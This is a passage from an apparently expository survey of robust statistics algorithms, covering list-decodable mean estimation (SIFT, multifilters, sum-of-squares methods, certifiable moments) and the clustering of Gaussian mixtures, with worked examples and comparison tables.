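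Without the rescaling, a single very distant cluster would dominate the scores, and that cluster might be the genuine one. After rescaling, the average score over all the data is exactly 40, while the inliers' average score is at most 20. At most 10 of this comes from the inliers' own spread, and at most V/β = 1/0.1 = 10 comes from the squared distance between their average and the overall average, by the inequality above.

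The inliers therefore lose weight proportionally at most half as fast as the data as a whole. When three quarters of the total weight is gone, the inliers still have at least half of theirs, so their share of the remaining weight has at least doubled. If the inliers' sample variance around μ is at most 1 in every direction, the final error is at most √(22/α), or 14.8 for α = 0.1.

SIFT can remove as few as one point per round, so its worst-case time is still quadratic in n. A faster version, FastSIFT, uses *matrix multiplicative weights*, a technique from semidefinite programming. It computes scores from the covariance matrices of several rounds, so it can handle many bad directions at once. The number of rounds then grows only as a power of log d. The running time is about nd/α + 1/α⁶, or 10¹⁰ operations in the example. A variant removes the 1/α⁶ term but increases the error by a factor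 of order √log(1/α).

The remaining factor of 1/α in nd/α comes from using principal component analysis (PCA) to find about 1/α top directions. *Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) avoided this factor by returning to multifilters, which need only one direction at a time. Two problems had made multifilters slow.

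A single extreme outlier can determine the direction of greatest variance, so a step may achieve little. The new algorithm instead multiplies random vectors by a high power of the covariance matrix and projects the data onto the resulting vectors. These combine all the directions of nearly maximal variance, so the depth of the tree grows only like a power of log d.

Second, with weights, every node of the tree must process the entire dataset, and the tree needs at least about 1/α nodes. The new algorithm drops points at random instead of reducing their weights, so each node processes only a subset of the data. Near the bottom of the tree, there may be about 1/α subsets, but each contains only about αn points, so processing all of them takes little more time than processing the full dataset once. The total time is of order n^(1+c)·d for any fixed c > 0, which also gives a faster way to cluster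 mixtures.

The table compares the algorithms for σ = 1. It leaves out constants, logarithmic factors in the running times, and log log factors in the errors. The 2017 multifilter requires light tails, while the others require only bounded covariance.

| Algorithm | Running time | Sample size n | Error | List length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues, 2016 | large polynomial | d/α | √(log(1/α)/α) | 1/α |
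| Degree-one multifilter, 2017 | polynomial | d⁴/α⁷ | log(1/α)/√α | 1/α |
| Weighted multifilter, 2020 | n²d/α² | d/α | log(1/α)/√α | 1/α |
| Cherapanamjeri, Mohanty and Yau, 2020 | nd/α^C, C ≥ 6 | d/α | 1/√α | 1/α |
| SIFT, 2020 | n²d/α | d/α | 1/√α | 1/α after merging |
| FastSIFT, 2020 | nd/α + 1/α⁶ | d/α | 1/√α | 1/α |
| Almost-linear multifilter, 2021 | n^(1+c)·d | d/α | log(1/α)/√α | 1/α |

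These worst-case bounds do not show how fast the algorithms would run on real data. The papers that introduced the weighted multifilter, SIFT and the almost-linear multifilter report no experiments. Diakonikolas and colleagues call their 2020 algorithm practically viable and expect it to need far fewer than n steps on reasonable data. Their evidence is that similar filters did so in experiments where outliers were a minority.

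### Sparse means

All the algorithms in the table need at least d/α points. Fewer may suffice if the mean is *sparse*, meaning that at most s of its d coordinates differ from zero. For example, when gene activity is measured relative to its normal level, a disease may change only 20 genes out of 10,000. *List-Decodable Sparse Mean Estimation via Difference-of-Pairs Filtering* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) gave the first efficient algorithm whose sample size depends on s and only logarithmically on d.

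They filter differences between pairs of points instead of the points themselves. The difference between two inliers has mean zero, whatever μ is, so the center of the inlier differences is known in advance. Pairs of inliers make up a fraction α² of all pairs, which is 1% for α = 0.1.

The filter removes pairs until the t-th moments of the remaining differences are small in every sparse direction. Checking every such direction exactly is computationally infeasible, so the algorithm searches for a sum-of-squares proof that the moments are small. If none exists, the same computation yields a polynomial whose average over all remaining pairs is much larger than its average over the genuine ones. The algorithm removes each pair with probability proportional to the polynomial's value on that pair. On average, at most a fraction α²/6 of the removed pairs are genuine, or one in 600 for α = 0.1.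 With probability at least 2/3, at least half of the genuine pairs remain.

The surviving pairs do not directly identify a cluster, since they may come from several clusters at once. The algorithm therefore treats them as a graph, in which two points are neighbors if their difference survived:

1. Pick a random data point and collect its neighbors.
2. Remove those that share too few neighbors with the rest of the group. Points with many neighbors in common must be close to each other, because if x − a and a − y are both small, so is x − y.
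3. Average the remaining points, keep the s largest coordinates of the result and set the others to zero.

If the random point is an inlier, the remaining group is likely to contain many other inliers. One run therefore succeeds with probability of order α, and about 1/α runs produce a list of about 1/α estimates that includes a good one. The error is of order α^(−O(1)/t) for fixed t. For Gaussian inliers, choosing t of order log(1/α) gives the optimal error of √log(1/α), but then the sample size and running time are no longer polynomial.

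The sparse algorithm saves samples only in extremely high dimension. Its proof uses on the order of (t·s·log d)^(5t) inliers, which is about 5 × 10²⁵ for t = 2, s = 20 and d = 10,000. In the same dimension, the algorithms for general means need only 100,000 points at α = 0.1. But increasing d from 10⁴ to 10⁸ multiplies their sample requirement by 10,000 and the sparse algorithm's by only 1,024.

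## Using higher moments for smaller error, 2017–2026

Multifilters and their successors became fast, but their error stayed near 1/√α. For Gaussian inliers, a short list can in principle achieve an error of √log(1/α). To get closer to that limit, an algorithm has to use information beyond the variance. In 2017, researchers found two ways to do this, one by extending the multifilter from linear projections to polynomials and the other by using the sum-of-squares method.

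### What the variance misses

Suppose α = 0.01 and the inliers come from N(μ, I). Along one direction v, the adversary places every outlier at 0, while the inliers' mean is at 10. In all perpendicular directions, the outliers have the same distribution as the inliers. The average of the data along v is then 0.1, and the variance is

0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 10² = 1.

The dataset has exactly the covariance of a clean Gaussian sample, but its average is 9.9 away from μ. An algorithm that uses only the average and the covariance cannot determine the direction v. For any α, the same construction produces a displacement of 1/√α that the covariance does not reveal.

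The fourth moment is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean. Along any direction, it equals 3 for a Gaussian with variance 1, but here it is about 102 along v. The displaced 1% of the data add only about 1 to the variance but about 100 to the fourth moment.

Conversely, a small fourth moment shows that μ is close. If μ lies at distance a from the average of the data, the inliers alone contribute 0.01 × (a⁴ + 6a² + 3) to the fourth moment in that direction. If the total is at most 3, a cannot exceed 3.8, whatever the outliers are. The same calculation works for other even moments:

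| Degree of the moment | Value for a Gaussian | Largest possible distance to μ at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 15 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 105 | 2.2 |

Shifting an α fraction of the points by a distance a adds about αa^t to the t-th moment, so a bound on that moment limits a to the order of α^(-1/t).

### Multifilters with polynomials

The degree-one multifilter looks for a linear projection with too much variance. In 2017, Diakonikolas and colleagues extended it to polynomials of any degree t, using Hermite polynomials scaled to have variance 1 under N(0, I). In the example, the relevant degree-two polynomial is p(x) = (x² − 1)/√2, where x is the distance from the average along v. Its average square would be 1 for a clean Gaussian sample but is about 50 for these data.

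To find such a polynomial, the algorithm computes the average product of every pair of degree-t Hermite polynomials over the data. The top eigenvector of the resulting matrix gives the combination with the largest average square. If that average square is small, the algorithm returns the average of the data. If this estimate were a distance a from the inliers' mean, one of the polynomials would average a^t/√(t!) over the inliers, which would add at least αa^(2t)/t! to its average square. Since the average square is small, the error is at most of order α^(-1/(2t)), apart from factors that depend on t and logarithms of 1/α.

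If some polynomial does have a large average square, trimming or splitting the data by the values of p(x), as the algorithm does with linear projections, requires knowing how widely these values vary among the inliers. Otherwise, the algorithm may cut off many inliers. For a linear projection, the inliers' variance is 1 regardless of μ. For the polynomial p above, it is 1 + 2a², where a is the unknown displacement. If a = 0, the inliers' values have standard deviation 1, but if a = 9.9, the standard deviation is 14. A large average square may be due to outliers or to inliers that are far from the average, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases.

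Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the unknown part of this variance is a combination of squares q(μ − m)², where m is the average of the data and each q is a known polynomial, so it is enough to check that every q(μ − m) is small. For degree two, the q's are linear, and the ordinary multifilter can check them. For higher degrees, they are products such as q(y) = y₁y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are coordinates of y.

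The solution is to replace q with a *multilinear* polynomial, which takes several points as separate arguments and is linear in each. For q(y) = y₁y₂, this is r(y, z) = (y₁z₂ + y₂z₁)/2. If y and z are two independent inliers, measured from m, the average of r(y, z) is exactly q(μ − m). The algorithm then substitutes random data points for the arguments, one at a time:

1. It examines the quadratic polynomial that gives the squared size of r(y, ·) for each choice of y. This polynomial is a weighted sum of squared linear projections of y, so the ordinary multifilter can test each projection.
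2. If some projection varies too much, the algorithm uses it to trim or split the data and starts again.
3. Otherwise, it fixes y at a random data point. What remains is a multilinear polynomial with one argument fewer, and the procedure repeats until a single linear projection is left.

If none of these tests leads to trimming or splitting, q(μ − m) is small. Once this holds for every q, the inliers' variance is bounded and the algorithm can safely use p itself. A random data point is an inlier with probability only about α, so the algorithm must try on the order of 1/α points for each argument. This is one reason the running time grows like (d/α)^O(t).

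A fixed t keeps the running time polynomial, and t of order 1/ε gives an error of order α^(-ε) for any fixed ε > 0. The paper's abstract omits the minus sign and gives the error as α^ε, which would mean that estimates improve as inliers become rarer. When t is of order log(1/α), the factor α^(-1/(2t)) is a constant, and the error is of order log(1/α)^(3/2), ignoring log log factors. The running time is then (d/α)^O(log(1/α)), which is not polynomial in d and 1/α.

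The full error bound is a constant times

α^(-1/(2t)) · √t · (t + log(1/α)) · log²(2 + log(1/α)).

Even if the constant is 1, the bound for t = 2 is smaller than 1/√α only when α is below about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest that their algorithm may be practical for small t, since it needs only eigenvectors and no semidefinite programming. But in 10,000 dimensions there are about 50 million Hermite polynomials of degree two, so the matrix has 2.5 × 10¹⁵ entries. The theorem's sample size is of order t!² · d^(4t)/α⁷, which is 4 × 10⁴⁶ in the same dimension for t = 2 and α = 0.01.

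### Writing the problem as polynomial equations

The polynomial multifilter compares the data with the exact moments of a Gaussian, so it does not extend to cases where less is known about the inliers. In *Better Agnostic Clustering via Relaxed Tensor Norms*, Kothari and Steinhardt (2017) used the sum-of-squares method to study whether upper bounds on a few moments are enough. Their 2018 paper with David Steurer combined these results with related work on estimating moments. Samuel Hopkins and Jerry Li developed a similar approach at the same time.

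The method starts by describing the desired answer as the solution of polynomial equations and inequalities. Here the answer is a subset of αn points with bounded moments. Each data point x_i gets a variable w_i, which is 1 if the point is in the subset and 0 if it is not. The subset's average is μ_w = Σ w_i x_i/(αn). For second moments, the conditions are:

- w_i² = w_i for every i, which forces each w_i to be 0 or 1
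- Σ w_i = αn
- Σ w_i ⟨x_i − μ_w, v⟩² ≤ αn for every vector v of length 1

If the inliers' sample variance is at most 1 in every direction, the inliers satisfy these conditions. Many other subsets may also satisfy them, and searching through all subsets takes exponential time.

The algorithm therefore solves an easier problem than finding a subset. It looks for a *pseudo-expectation* Ẽ, which assigns a number to every polynomial in the variables up to some fixed degree. Ẽ must share some properties of an average over randomly chosen valid subsets: it is linear, Ẽ[1] = 1, it satisfies the conditions above, and Ẽ[p²] is never negative. Semidefinite programming can find such an Ẽ in polynomial time for any fixed degree.

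These averages might not come from any actual random subset. However, the pseudo-expectation still satisfies every inequality that has a sum-of-squares proof, which is a proof from the conditions that uses only the fact that squares are not negative. For example, w_i ≤ 1 has such a proof because 1 − w_i = (1 − w_i)² whenever w_i² = w_i.

### The degree-two case

Let μ_S be the average of the inliers, u = μ_w − μ_S the difference between the two averages, and q the fraction of the inliers that the subset contains. For every inlier x_i,

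⟨u, v⟩ = ⟨x_i − μ_S, v⟩ − ⟨x_i − μ_w, v⟩.

The inequality (a − b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² has a sum-of-squares proof, since the difference between the two sides is (a + b)². Applying it to the inliers in the subset and adding up the results gives q⟨u, v⟩² ≤ 2 + 2 = 4. The first 2 comes from the inliers' bounded variance and the second from the subset's. Choosing v in the direction of u gives

q‖u‖² ≤ 4.

This step also has a sum-of-squares proof, so Ẽ[q‖u‖²] ≤ 4 for every valid pseudo-expectation.

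The bound is useless if q is 0, which could happen if the pseudo-expectation describes a single cluster of outliers. To prevent this, the algorithm chooses the valid pseudo-expectation with the smallest Σ Ẽ[w_i]², which spreads the weight as evenly as possible. This idea comes from 2019 work on linear regression. Mixing in a little of the true solution, the set of inliers, gives another valid pseudo-expectation, whose sum of squares cannot be smaller. This implies that the inliers' weights Ẽ[w_i] add up to at least Σ Ẽ[w_i]² over all points. Since all n weights add up to αn, this sum of squares is at least α²n, so the inliers have at least a fraction α of the total weight.

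The last task is to convert the pseudo-expectation into a list, a step called *rounding*:

1. Pick a data point i with probability Ẽ[w_i]/(αn).
2. Add Ẽ[w_i μ_w]/Ẽ[w_i] to the list. This would be the average of μ_w over the subsets that contain point i, if there were an actual random subset.
3. Repeat.

The chosen point is an inlier with probability at least α. When it is, the expected squared distance between the new entry and μ_S is at most 4/α, so the squared distance is at most 8/α at least half the time. Each draw therefore has probability at least α/2 of producing an estimate within √(8/α) of μ_S. For α = 0.01, this error bound is about 28, and around 920 draws are enough to include such an estimate with 99% probability.

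For second moments, this method matches the error of other algorithms but is slower. The proof uses polynomials of degree six, so even with 1,000 data points the pseudo-expectation consists of more than 10¹⁵ numbers. But the same argument works for higher moments. If the inliers' t-th moments are at most B^t, replacing squares with t-th powers gives q‖u‖^t ≤ (2B)^t and an error of at most 2B(2/α)^(1/t). For Gaussian inliers and α = 0.01, this bound falls from 28 at t = 2 to 9.9 at t = 4 and 6.7 at t = 12, then rises because B grows with t.

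Kothari and Steinhardt's algorithm instead builds on Charikar and colleagues' 2016 algorithm. For second moments, its limit on how closely the examples' parameters can fit the data is equivalent by duality to the 2016 algorithm's common ellipse. It replaces the earlier algorithm's complicated random partitions with a search for stable sets. Hopkins and Tiegel (2026), in *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2→q Norm, and Applications*, give the error of the 2018 version as B/α^(2/t), up to a factor that depends only on t, which improves on 1/√α only when t is larger than 4.

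### Why the moments must be certifiable

The third condition on the subset must hold for every direction v. For second moments, this depends on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, which is easy to compute. But finding the direction with the largest fourth moment is hard, and even approximating that moment is hard in general.

The sum-of-squares method replaces the condition with a stricter one that it can check. It requires the polynomial

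B^t‖v‖^t − (average of ⟨x − μ_w, v⟩^t over the subset)

to be a sum of squares of polynomials in v. Such an expression proves that the moment is at most B^t in every direction at once. If the inliers have bounded moments but no such proof exists, the true solution violates the stricter condition and the guarantee fails. The inliers' distribution must therefore be *certifiable*, meaning that its moment bound has a low-degree sum-of-squares proof.

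A simple example is a distribution whose d coordinates are independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. Its fourth moment in direction v is 3‖v‖⁴ − 2(v₁⁴ + … + v_d⁴). Subtracting this moment from 3‖v‖⁴ leaves 2(v₁⁴ + … + v_d⁴), which is a sum of squares.

Kothari and Steinhardt proved certifiability for a much larger class, the distributions that satisfy a *Poincaré inequality*. A distribution satisfies it if, for every differentiable function f, the variance of f(x) is at most σ² times the average squared length of the gradient of f. The class includes all Gaussians whose variance is at most σ² in every direction. It excludes distributions in which a region of very low probability separates two regions of high probability.

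The proof for fourth moments is short. For any symmetric matrix A, the function f(x) = (x − μ)ᵀA(x − μ) has gradient 2A(x − μ), so the Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of f by 4σ⁴ times the sum of the squared entries of A. Both sides of this bound are quadratic in the entries of A, so their difference is a nonnegative quadratic form, and every such form is a sum of squares. Setting A = vvᵀ then gives a sum-of-squares proof that ⟨x − μ, v⟩² has variance at most 4σ⁴‖v‖⁴. Adding the square of its mean, which is at most σ⁴‖v‖⁴, bounds the fourth moment by 5σ⁴‖v‖⁴. For N(μ, I), the fourth moment is exactly 3‖v‖⁴. Higher moments require more complicated polynomials, but the idea is the same.

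The sample must be large enough for the certificate to carry over to it. For fourth moments, Kothari and Steinhardt's theorem requires (2d log(2d/δ))² inliers, where δ is the probability of failure. With d = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, that is about 8 × 10¹⁰ inliers.

They did not know whether every sub-Gaussian distribution is certifiable, even for fourth moments. Light tails alone give no obvious sum-of-squares proof of the moment bounds. In 2024, Diakonikolas, Hopkins, Pensia and Tiegel proved that all sub-Gaussian distributions are certifiable. The sum-of-squares algorithms therefore work for any sub-Gaussian inliers, even if the distribution does not satisfy a Poincaré inequality or have independent coordinates.

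### Reaching the optimal error for Gaussians

The first efficient sum-of-squares algorithms were slow partly because they had a variable for every data point. Their running time was polynomial in n^t · d^t. In 2019, Raghavendra and Yau published an algorithm that solves one sum-of-squares program inside another and takes time exponential in a power of 1/α.

The 2022 difference-of-pairs filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues avoids both problems and also works for means that are not sparse. Its sum-of-squares program has variables only for the direction v. The data enter as coefficients, so the running time is polynomial in n · d^t. The filter works with differences between points, so it also avoids the unknown mean that made the polynomial multifilter so complicated.

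For Gaussian inliers, the filter's error is of order √t/α^(C/t) for some constant C. Setting t = C log(1/α) gives the optimal order, √log(1/α). Chen and colleagues use the general version of this algorithm for their initial estimates and give its sample size as d^O(log(1/α)).

Achieving the optimal error takes a great deal of computation. For d = 10,000 and α = 0.01, d^log(1/α) is about 10¹⁸, even if the constant in the exponent is 1. Lower bounds for statistical query algorithms suggest that a computational requirement of this kind is unavoidable.

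### Inliers with bounded moments and no certificate

Many heavy-tailed distributions have bounded fourth moments without being sub-Gaussian or satisfying a Poincaré inequality. For these, one can look for a weaker certificate, which proves a larger bound than the true one. The problem is equivalent to approximating the *2→q norm* of a matrix X whose rows are the data points, measured from their mean:

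‖X‖₂→q = the maximum, over vectors v of length 1, of (Σ |⟨x_i, v⟩|^q)^(1/q).

Apart from a factor that depends on n, this is the q-th root of the largest q-th moment in any direction.

For q = 4, a standard method arranges the fourth moments in a d²-by-d² matrix and computes its largest eigenvalue. The resulting bound on the norm can be too large by a factor of d^(1/4), which is 10 in 10,000 dimensions. Guth, Maldague and Urschel's 2025 method, combined with a known way to reduce the number of rows, lowers this factor to d^(1/6), or 4.6. In May 2026, Hopkins and Tiegel reduced it to d^(1/8), or 3.2. For general even q, their factor is d^(1/4 − 1/(2q)).

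Their proof for q = 4 begins with the matrix M_v, the average of ⟨x_i, v⟩² x_i x_iᵀ over the data. The fourth moment in direction v is vᵀM_v v, which is at most the Frobenius norm of M_v (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The square of this norm is the average, over all pairs i and j, of

⟨x_i, v⟩² ⟨x_j, v⟩² ⟨x_i, x_j⟩².

For each i, averaging over j gives ⟨x_i, v⟩² · vᵀM_i v, where M_i is the average of ⟨x_i, x_j⟩² x_j x_jᵀ over j and does not depend on v. Replacing vᵀM_i v with the largest eigenvalue λ_i of M_i can only increase the total. The new total is at most the largest eigenvalue of the average of λ_i x_i x_iᵀ over i.

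All these eigenvalues are easy to compute. If the true fourth moment is at most 1 in every direction, the last eigenvalue is at most d, so the method proves a fourth-moment bound of √d. Taking the fourth root gives the factor d^(1/8). Hopkins and Tiegel also convert this argument into a sum-of-squares proof, so every distribution with bounded q-th moments is certifiable with a bound larger by their factor.

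With the 2018 algorithm, the resulting error for list-decodable means is of order

d^(1/4 − 1/(2q))/α^(2/q).

For q = 4, the error is d^(1/8)/√α, which is worse than the 1/√α of algorithms that use only the covariance. For q = 6, it is smaller than 1/√α only when α is below 1/d, and then a random inlier is a better estimate. The error first improves on both methods at q = 8. With d = 10,000 and α = 0.0001, it is about 56, compared with 100 for either of the other two, ignoring constants.

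Part of this weakness comes from the factor α^(-2/q) in the 2018 algorithm. The rounding procedure described for the degree-two case reduces this factor to α^(-1/q). With the new certificate for q = 4, that procedure gives an error of order d^(1/8)/α^(1/4), or about 32 in the same example.

Better certificates would reduce these errors further, but under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about the difficulty of logical satisfiability problems, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the 2→4 norm within a constant factor. Approximating it within a factor of d^ε for every fixed ε > 0 remains possible, but Hopkins and Tiegel show that the natural sum-of-squares approach would need degree at least 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, to do so.

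## Separating mixtures of Gaussians, 2017–2026

In a mixture of k distributions, each data point comes from one of k components, chosen at random with fixed weights. All the points are genuine, but to someone studying a single component, the points from the other k − 1 are outliers, so Charikar and colleagues also applied their algorithm to mixtures. In 2017, better algorithms could separate Gaussian components whose means are much closer together.

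### From a list of means to clusters

Suppose a mixture has k components, each with weight at least α. A list-decoding algorithm runs the same way whichever component is of interest, so its guarantee holds for each of them. If the probability of failure is well below 1/k, the guarantee is likely to hold for all k components at once, and one list of about 1/α candidates then contains a good estimate of every mean. The list may also contain several candidates for the same mean, and some that are not near any mean.

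Diakonikolas and colleagues turned such a list into clusters in 2017. In the simplest case, component i is N(μ_i, I) and any two means are at least S apart:

1. Run the list-decoding algorithm.
2. Draw a new sample and assign each point to its nearest candidate.
3. Drop a candidate unless it and the candidates within S/10 of it together received at least a fraction 2α/3 of the points.
4. Merge the remaining candidates that are at most S/3 apart. The points assigned to each merged group form a cluster.
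5. Estimate the mean of each cluster from its points.

The method works because few points end up with a bad candidate. Let x be a sample from N(μ_i, I), h′ a candidate at a small distance b from μ_i, and h a candidate at a larger distance a. Then x is closer to h than to h′ only if its projection onto the line through them lies beyond their midpoint. For this, x must deviate from μ_i along the line by at least

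(a² − b²)/(2‖h − h′‖) ≥ (a − b)/2.

The inequality holds because ‖h − h′‖ is at most a + b. Along any fixed line, the deviation is a Gaussian with variance 1, so it is this large with probability at most exp(−(a − b)²/8). The sum of these probabilities over all the candidates is small once a − b is a large enough multiple of √log(1/α).

The dimension does not matter, because the noise perpendicular to the line adds the same amount to both squared distances. This holds in 10,000 dimensions, where a sample lies about 100 units from even the best candidate. Step 2 needs a new sample because the candidates depend on the first one and the bound requires a line fixed in advance.

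Nearly all samples from component i therefore go to candidates near μ_i. Step 4 correctly merges the candidates near each mean, because they are close together and candidates near different means are almost S apart. The proof assumes S is at least 100 times the list's error.

### An example with four components

Let four equal components in 100 dimensions have their means at the corners of a square with side S = 30, and let the new sample have 4,000 points. Suppose the list has six candidates, which all lie in the plane of the square:

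| Candidate | Distance to nearest mean | Points received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.4 from (0, 0) | about 750 | Merge with next |
| (−1, 2) | 2.2 from (0, 0) | about 250 | Merge with previous |
| (29, −1) | 1.4 from (30, 0) | about 1,000 | Keep |
| (1, 31) | 1.4 from (0, 30) | about 1,000 | Keep |
| (31, 29) | 1.4 from (30, 30) | about 1,000 | Keep |
| (8, 0) | 8 from (0, 0) | 0 | Drop |

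The first two candidates share the points of one component. The second has fewer than the required 667 points, but step 3 keeps it because the first is only 2.2 away. The last candidate is not near any component's mean. A sample from the component at (0, 0) is closer to this candidate than to (1, 1) only if it deviates by (64 − 2)/(2 × 7.07) = 4.4 standard deviations, which happens about six times in a million.

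After merging, four clusters of about 1,000 points each remain. Each cluster's average is about √(100/1,000) ≈ 0.3 from the true mean, much closer than the candidates were.

The method also tolerates outliers if their fraction of the data is less than a quarter of the smallest weight. In this example, if 1% of the data are outliers, they can make up at most about 4% of any cluster, so the ordinary filter for a minority of outliers can estimate the means in step 5.

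### How far apart the means must be

The reduction turns an error bound for list-decodable estimation into a condition on the separation between components. With k equally weighted components, α is 1/k, so an error of order 1/√α requires a separation of order √k, and an error of order √log(1/α) requires a separation of order √log k.

If the means of 1,000 Gaussians are known and 9 standard deviations apart, the midpoint argument shows that a sample is closest to a wrong mean with probability at most 0.34%. Regev and Vijayaraghavan proved in 2017 that a separation of order √log k is necessary and sufficient for learning k equal spherical Gaussians from polynomially many samples. Their method takes time exponential in the dimension.

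The best polynomial-time result still dated from 2002, when Vempala and Wang separated spherical Gaussians whose means were a distance S of about k^(1/4) apart. Their algorithm projects the data onto the k directions of largest variance, whose span approximately contains the means, and then compares distances between points. In k dimensions, the squared distance between two points from the same component is about 2k, with variation of order √k. For points from different components, the squared distance is larger by about S², which exceeds the variation only if S is larger than about k^(1/4).

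If the components are only known to have variance at most σ² = 1 in every direction, their means must be separated by a distance of order √k. For example, suppose there are 101 equally likely components in 101 dimensions. A sample from component i is 10 in coordinate i and in one other coordinate chosen at random, and 0 elsewhere. Each component's variance is at most 1 in every direction, and the means are 14 apart. But a point that is 10 in coordinates 3 and 8 is equally likely to come from component 3 or component 8, so even someone who knew all the means would assign half the points to the wrong component.

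Charikar and colleagues stated that their algorithm can separate a mixture of k components with bounded covariance at a separation of order √k, up to logarithmic factors, even with additional adversarial data. In 2021, Diakonikolas and colleagues pointed out that the earlier clustering method needs sub-Gaussian components and returns more than 2k clusters instead of k. Their own algorithm requires only bounded covariance and assigns 99% of the points correctly, again at a separation of about √k. It uses their almost-linear-time multifilter to produce the list. For sub-Gaussian components, which rarely produce points far from the mean, a version of the algorithm assigns every point correctly with high probability.

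Gaussian components can be much closer together, because using higher moments reduces the error of the list. With polynomials of degree t, the 2017 multifilter separates k equal components at a distance of order k^(1/(2t)), apart from factors that depend on t and log k. Hopkins and Li reached similar separations at the same time with the sum-of-squares method, as did Kothari, Steinhardt and Steurer. Components at distance k^ε can therefore be separated in polynomial time for any fixed ε > 0. Setting t to order log k reduces the distance to about log^(3/2) k, but adds a factor of k^(log k) to the running time.

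The 2022 difference-of-pairs filter achieves the optimal error, which reduces the required separation to order √log k, but its running time is also not polynomial.

| k | √k | k^(1/4) | log^(3/2) k | √log k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 | 9.9 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 28 | 3.0 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 79 | 4.3 |

Ignoring constants, log^(3/2) k is smaller than k^(1/4) only for mixtures with more than about 24 million components. The 2017 results therefore matter mainly for understanding the limits of efficient algorithms.

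### Close to the limit in polynomial time

Separating Gaussians whose distance grows only like a power of log k requires moments whose degree t grows with k. A table of degree-t moments has d^t entries, so an algorithm that writes it down cannot run in polynomial time. *Clustering Mixtures with Almost Optimal Separation in Polynomial Time* (Li and Liu, 2021) showed how to use these moments without computing the table. For any fixed c > 0, its algorithm separates Gaussians with identity covariance at a distance of order (log k)^(1/2 + c). The running time and sample size are polynomial in d and k, provided that every weight is at least some fixed power of 1/k.

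The algorithm decides for each pair of samples X and X′ whether they come from the same component. If they do, the scaled difference (X − X′)/√2 is a sample from N(0, I). Otherwise, it is a sample from N(m, I), where m has length at least S/√2.

For a sample from N(m, I), the degree-t Hermite polynomials have averages equal to the products of t coordinates of m, which together form a vector of length ‖m‖^t. If m is zero, the average is zero, and random variation in any one direction is at most about t^(t/2). If ‖m‖ is (log k)^(1/2 + c) and t is of order log k/log log k, then ‖m‖^t exceeds this variation by a factor of about (log k)^(ct), which is a power of k.

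The variation is this small only in a single direction, and there are d^t directions. However, the average vectors span at most one direction for each pair of components, or about k²/2 in total. Projecting onto this subspace removes nearly all the noise. The algorithm finds the subspace one degree at a time:

1. Start with a projection that reduces the vector of degree s − 1 to K numbers, where K is the dimension of the subspace.
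2. Multiply these numbers by each of the d coordinates, which gives only dK numbers for degree s.
3. Estimate a dK-by-dK matrix from the data and keep its top K eigenvectors as the next projection.

The result is a chain of t small matrices. To apply the chain quickly, the algorithm replaces the Hermite polynomials with random polynomials that have the same averages but are sums of polynomially many simple products. It then assigns X and X′ to the same component if the projected vector is short.

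Li and Liu extended the method to components that are shifted copies of one distribution satisfying a Poincaré inequality. The algorithm needs samples from that distribution, and the largest distance between means must be at most polynomial in the smallest. Here the required separation is (log k)^(1 + c). Some of these distributions have exponential tails, and those require a separation of at least order log k.

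Both results assume that every point comes from the mixture, which is not given in list-decodable learning. Separating clean Gaussian components therefore appears easier than list-decodable mean estimation, where evidence suggests that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves error √log(1/α).

### Unequal spherical variances

The 2017 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues also covers components N(μ_i, σ_i² I) with different, unknown variances. The distance between two means must then be large compared with σ_i + σ_j. The unknown variances cause problems because the list-decoding algorithm needs the inliers' variance as an input, and the merging step needs a threshold for which candidates count as close.

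The algorithm solves the first problem by using distances between points. Two samples from component i are about σ_i√(2d) apart, so the algorithm collects the distances that occur for many pairs and derives a set of guesses for the variance from them. Successive guesses differ by a factor of 1 + 1/(10d), and the algorithm produces a list for each guess.

The guessed variance does not need to be exact. If the guess σ′² is below σ² by at most this factor, the density of N(μ, σ² I) is everywhere at least (σ′/σ)^d times the density of N(μ, σ′² I), and (σ′/σ)^d ≥ exp(−1/20) > 0.95. At least 95% of the component can therefore be treated as a Gaussian with the guessed variance, and the rest as outliers. However, the algorithm may need many guesses. In 10,000 dimensions, it needs about 139,000 to cover a range in which the largest variance is four times the smallest, although it can first reduce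 the dimension to a function of k.

For the second problem, the algorithm estimates a standard deviation for each point x from the radius of the smallest ball around x that contains a fraction α/2 of the sample. It keeps a candidate obtained with the guess σ′ only if enough points near the candidate have estimates between σ′/3 and 3σ′. It merges two candidates if the distance between them is small relative to the sum of their guesses, which prevents it from combining several small clusters into one large one.

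### Arbitrary covariances and a few outliers

If the covariances are arbitrary, two components may have the same mean or overlap almost completely, and then no method can recover the clusters. A more realistic aim is to return a mixture of k Gaussians that is close to the true one in *total variation distance*. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for those that do not overlap.

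Without outliers, Moitra and Valiant, and independently Belkin and Sinha, solved this problem in 2010 in polynomial time for any fixed k. Moitra and Valiant's method combines estimates from one-dimensional projections. But in a random direction, the total variation distance between two components may be only of order 1/√d. In 10,000 dimensions that is about 1%, so a similar share of outliers can hide the difference.

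Two groups overcame this obstacle independently in late 2020. *Robustly Learning Mixtures of k Arbitrary Gaussians* (Bakshi, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020) makes no assumptions about the weights or covariances, apart from limits on numerical precision. The algorithm uses d^O(k) samples, up to factors that depend on the fraction of outliers η, which is now small. It first uses the sum-of-squares method to split the data wherever two components barely overlap, then rescales each part so that its overall covariance is close to the identity.

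The remaining components overlap, so the algorithm estimates their parameters from moments, and here it needs a list. Suppose all means are zero and let A = Σ_i − I for one component. Its contribution to the fourth Hermite moments, before weighting, is a table with entries

(A_ab A_ce + A_ac A_be + A_ae A_bc)/3.

If we multiply each entry by x_c y_e for two vectors x and y and sum over c and e, the result is the matrix

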